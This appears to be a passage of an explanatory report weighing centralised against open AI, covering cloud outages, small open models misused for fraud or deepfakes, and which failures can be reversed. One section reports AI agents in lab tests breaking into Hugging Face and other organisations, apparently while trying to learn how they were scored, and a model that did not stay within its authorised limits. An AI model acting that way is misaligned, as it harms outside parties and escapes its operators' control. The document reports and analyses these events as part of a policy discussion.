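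A large provider can hire better engineers than a clinic can, so the third row fairly describes what many clinics gain by sharing. They would have a tenth as many failures overall, but all 1,000 would still fail together about once every three years. Splitting the clinics between two providers makes it more common for half of them to fail together, but all of them would fail together on only about one day in 27 years.

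Backups give the best result in the table, and a backup can be as simple as paper forms and a telephone. On a day when the shared service failed, the backup would also fail at about 100 clinics. But this calculation assumes that the backups are separate from the main service, which they aren't if they need the same network or login.

A bad update can be harder to notice than an outage. If an update made a shared AI model overlook a common illness, clinicians at all 1,000 clinics might get the same wrong advice for weeks. If the clinics used several different models, someone might notice that one clinic was finding far fewer cases than its neighbours.

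### The Microsoft outage of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, many organisations lost access to Microsoft 365, which includes Outlook email, the meeting service Teams and the AI assistant Copilot. The outage lasted over 24 hours, according to *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026). Users in 74 countries and territories reported problems, according to *The Outage Flu of 2026* (CityNews, 2026).

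Several faults combined to cause the outage. A hidden software defect overloaded the servers, Teams sent a surge of traffic when it switched to backup systems, and some equipment was already offline for an unrelated reason. Microsoft found no sign of an attack. Repairs took a long time because restored services could stop responding again when everyone returned to them, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Admits Outage Fix 'Is Not Taking as Expected'* (2026).

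The outage affected many essential services. British police forces couldn't receive online crime reports, and pharmacists warned that prescriptions might be late, according to Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026). Hospitals in Canada lost email, CityNews reports. In Worcestershire, England, people couldn't log in to the council's portals for adults' and children's social care, because the portals confirmed each login by email. Hidden dependences of this kind make a backup less independent of the main system than it looks.

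Older technology did much to keep services going. Worcestershire gave out telephone numbers for urgent referrals, and some Japanese companies seemingly went back to fax machines, according to Engadget's *Microsoft services are returning after an outage took down Outlook, Teams*. Engadget also reports that the outage affected calls to emergency services, though UKNIP's *Microsoft Outage Disrupts UK Police, NHS and Schools* reports that the health service in north-east England knew of no such effects in its area. The ratings firm Morningstar DBRS estimated insured losses at $300 million to $500 million, which doesn't measure how many patients were treated late.

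Comparing the numbers of delayed appointments and prescriptions in the National Health Service (NHS) in England and Northern Ireland on 13 November could help to show how much regional purchasing limits a shared failure. *NHS among UK services impacted by global Microsoft outage* (Lowden and Pye, 2026) explains that NHS England has had a central contract with Microsoft since 2023 and agreed in 2026 to give Copilot to half a million staff, whereas Northern Ireland buys its technology regionally and doesn't rely mainly on Microsoft.

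This was mainly an email failure, so a clinic whose AI model ran elsewhere could have kept using it. But as hospitals get their AI assistant from the same company as their email, one fault can disable both.

Large outages also seem to be getting more frequent. Financial Express cites a tracker that recorded 18 major outages at four large cloud providers between January and 10 November 2026, or about one every 17 days. The same tracker recorded 44 in the previous six years combined, although some of the increase could come from better recording.

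Central providers also have advantages in recovering from failures. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, drones damaged several Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Haranas writes that Amazon's customers had to move their work to its other data centres. A hospital that relied on a single server in its basement would have had nowhere to move its work if that server were damaged.

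### When the laboratories' own agents cause harm

AI companies restrict their strongest models largely to keep attackers from misusing them. In 2026, however, some of the companies' own AI agents got into other organisations' systems.

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. METR investigated and found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents took part, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scoring them. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, the Anadolu Agency reported. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites.

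Nobody had stolen these models, and no customer had misused them. The incidents show that keeping a model inside a careful company doesn't keep outsiders safe from it. A developer may face some risks that its customers don't, because it runs models before they are ready for release and sometimes turns off their safeguards to test them.

Central control helped after the attack on Hugging Face. The agents ran on OpenAI's systems, so OpenAI could contain them, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research could investigate. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training. In September it paused more work and, according to Reuters, shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests. Anthropic temporarily stopped its external hacking tests. If someone had run similar agents from a downloaded model on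 rented computers, investigators might never have found out who was responsible.

The companies did less well at noticing the problem. The attack ended on 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't realise until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Anthropic's tests may already have been going wrong at the start of April, over three months before its disclosure. Each company also decided for itself how long to pause, although it loses money and ground to its rivals while it waits. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, less than two months after its September pause.

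### Small models that nobody can recall

A developer can't recall a published model or keep its safeguards in place. Governments could try to stop the most dangerous models before publication, but many of their rules cover only large models.

The European Union's AI Act, for example, sets a threshold for systemic risk at 10²⁵ training operations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. A model with 30 billion parameters that learned from 15 trillion tokens would therefore need

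6 × (30 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 2.7 × 10²⁴

operations, about a quarter of the threshold.

In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026), a researcher at the think tank RAND, examined what models of up to 30 billion parameters might let criminals do. Puri first collected test scores for more than 5,000 open models and tracked how large a model had to be to beat each of several scores. The size needed to beat a score of 35% fell about tenfold in a year.

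Puri then estimated the computing power needed for four kinds of harm: fraudulent emails, cloned voices, fake nude images and political posts from automated accounts. Puri based the scale of most of these on real cases. For the political posts, the case was a campaign around the Brexit referendum in which 13,000 automated accounts posted about 65,000 messages in two weeks. Puri measured how much computation it takes to generate each kind of text, image or sound, then ran simulations with different model sizes and numbers of messages to produce a range for each harm. Puri also widened these ranges tenfold in each direction to allow for things the simulations had missed.

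A single older data-centre chip or a powerful Apple desktop computer could meet most of the estimates. Ten of the older chips would exceed the highest estimates for all four campaigns. American export controls covered neither type of chip at the time.

Puri concludes that governments can't solve this by lowering the limits on computing power, because they would also block ordinary work. He says every legitimate task he examined needs more computation than any of the harmful campaigns, but his own figures don't seem to support this for the smallest tasks. Even at the low end of his assumptions, generating 50,000 posts of 50 tokens each with a 2-billion-parameter model would take about 10¹⁶ operations. That is at least 100 times more than the 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ he estimates for transcribing a day of calls at a 20-person call centre. His main conclusion still holds, because a limit low enough to stop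 the posts would also stop researchers from predicting the structures of 559 proteins, which takes 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ operations.

The estimates show that criminals could afford to run small models, but not that the campaigns would work. Puri acknowledges that developers may have tuned their models to do well on tests, and that nobody has fully shown that models this small are good enough. He cites some evidence that they are, from an experiment in which models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more persuasive about politics than a human control group.

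One case in the study shows how hard it is to withdraw a model after its release. DeepNude, an app released in 2019, turned photographs of real people into fake nude images. People downloaded it over 95,000 times in its first week. After the original code was removed, copies appeared on other sites, and some still exist.

Most of the defence therefore has to happen where the harm occurs, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue. A company can require staff to confirm any unusual payment by phoning a number they already have. Someone whose picture is used in a fake image has no equally good protection, although websites can remove copies and police can pursue whoever made the image.

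### Which failures people can reverse

The dangers of central control and wide distribution differ in who could repair the damage:

| Failure | Who could reverse it | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| A provider's service goes down | The provider's engineers, usually within hours or days | Missed treatment and lost business |
| A developer's agents break into outside systems | The developer can stop the agents, and the victims can repair their systems | Any information that got out |
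| A hosted model proves dangerous | The provider, or a government that orders it to act | Harm done before the model was withdrawn |
| An open model proves dangerous | Nobody, though defenders can make it less useful | Every copy that people keep |
| A small group seizes power with AI | Other states, or officials who still control some forces | Possibly the new regime, permanently |
| People gradually lose influence | Voters, workers and governments, if they act early | Possibly everything they have lost |

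A company that keeps a model on its own servers can still publish it later, which is a strong argument for waiting when nobody knows how dangerous the model is. The argument is weaker when the concern is the power that comes with holding the model, because a company or government that has spent years as the sole owner of the strongest AI may not want to share it, and may by then be able to ignore requests to do so.

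The worst failures of both approaches could be permanent. With an open model, too many people have copies for anyone to collect them all. After a coup, the few people able to reverse the damage would have strong reasons not to.

A country can keep some failures reversible if it leaves certain jobs to people even when AI could do them faster. For example, it could require that only human soldiers and police carry out orders to use force against its own citizens. This would slow the country's response to a real uprising. A determined leader could also try to repeal the rule, but he would have to do so while there were still soldiers who could refuse to help him.
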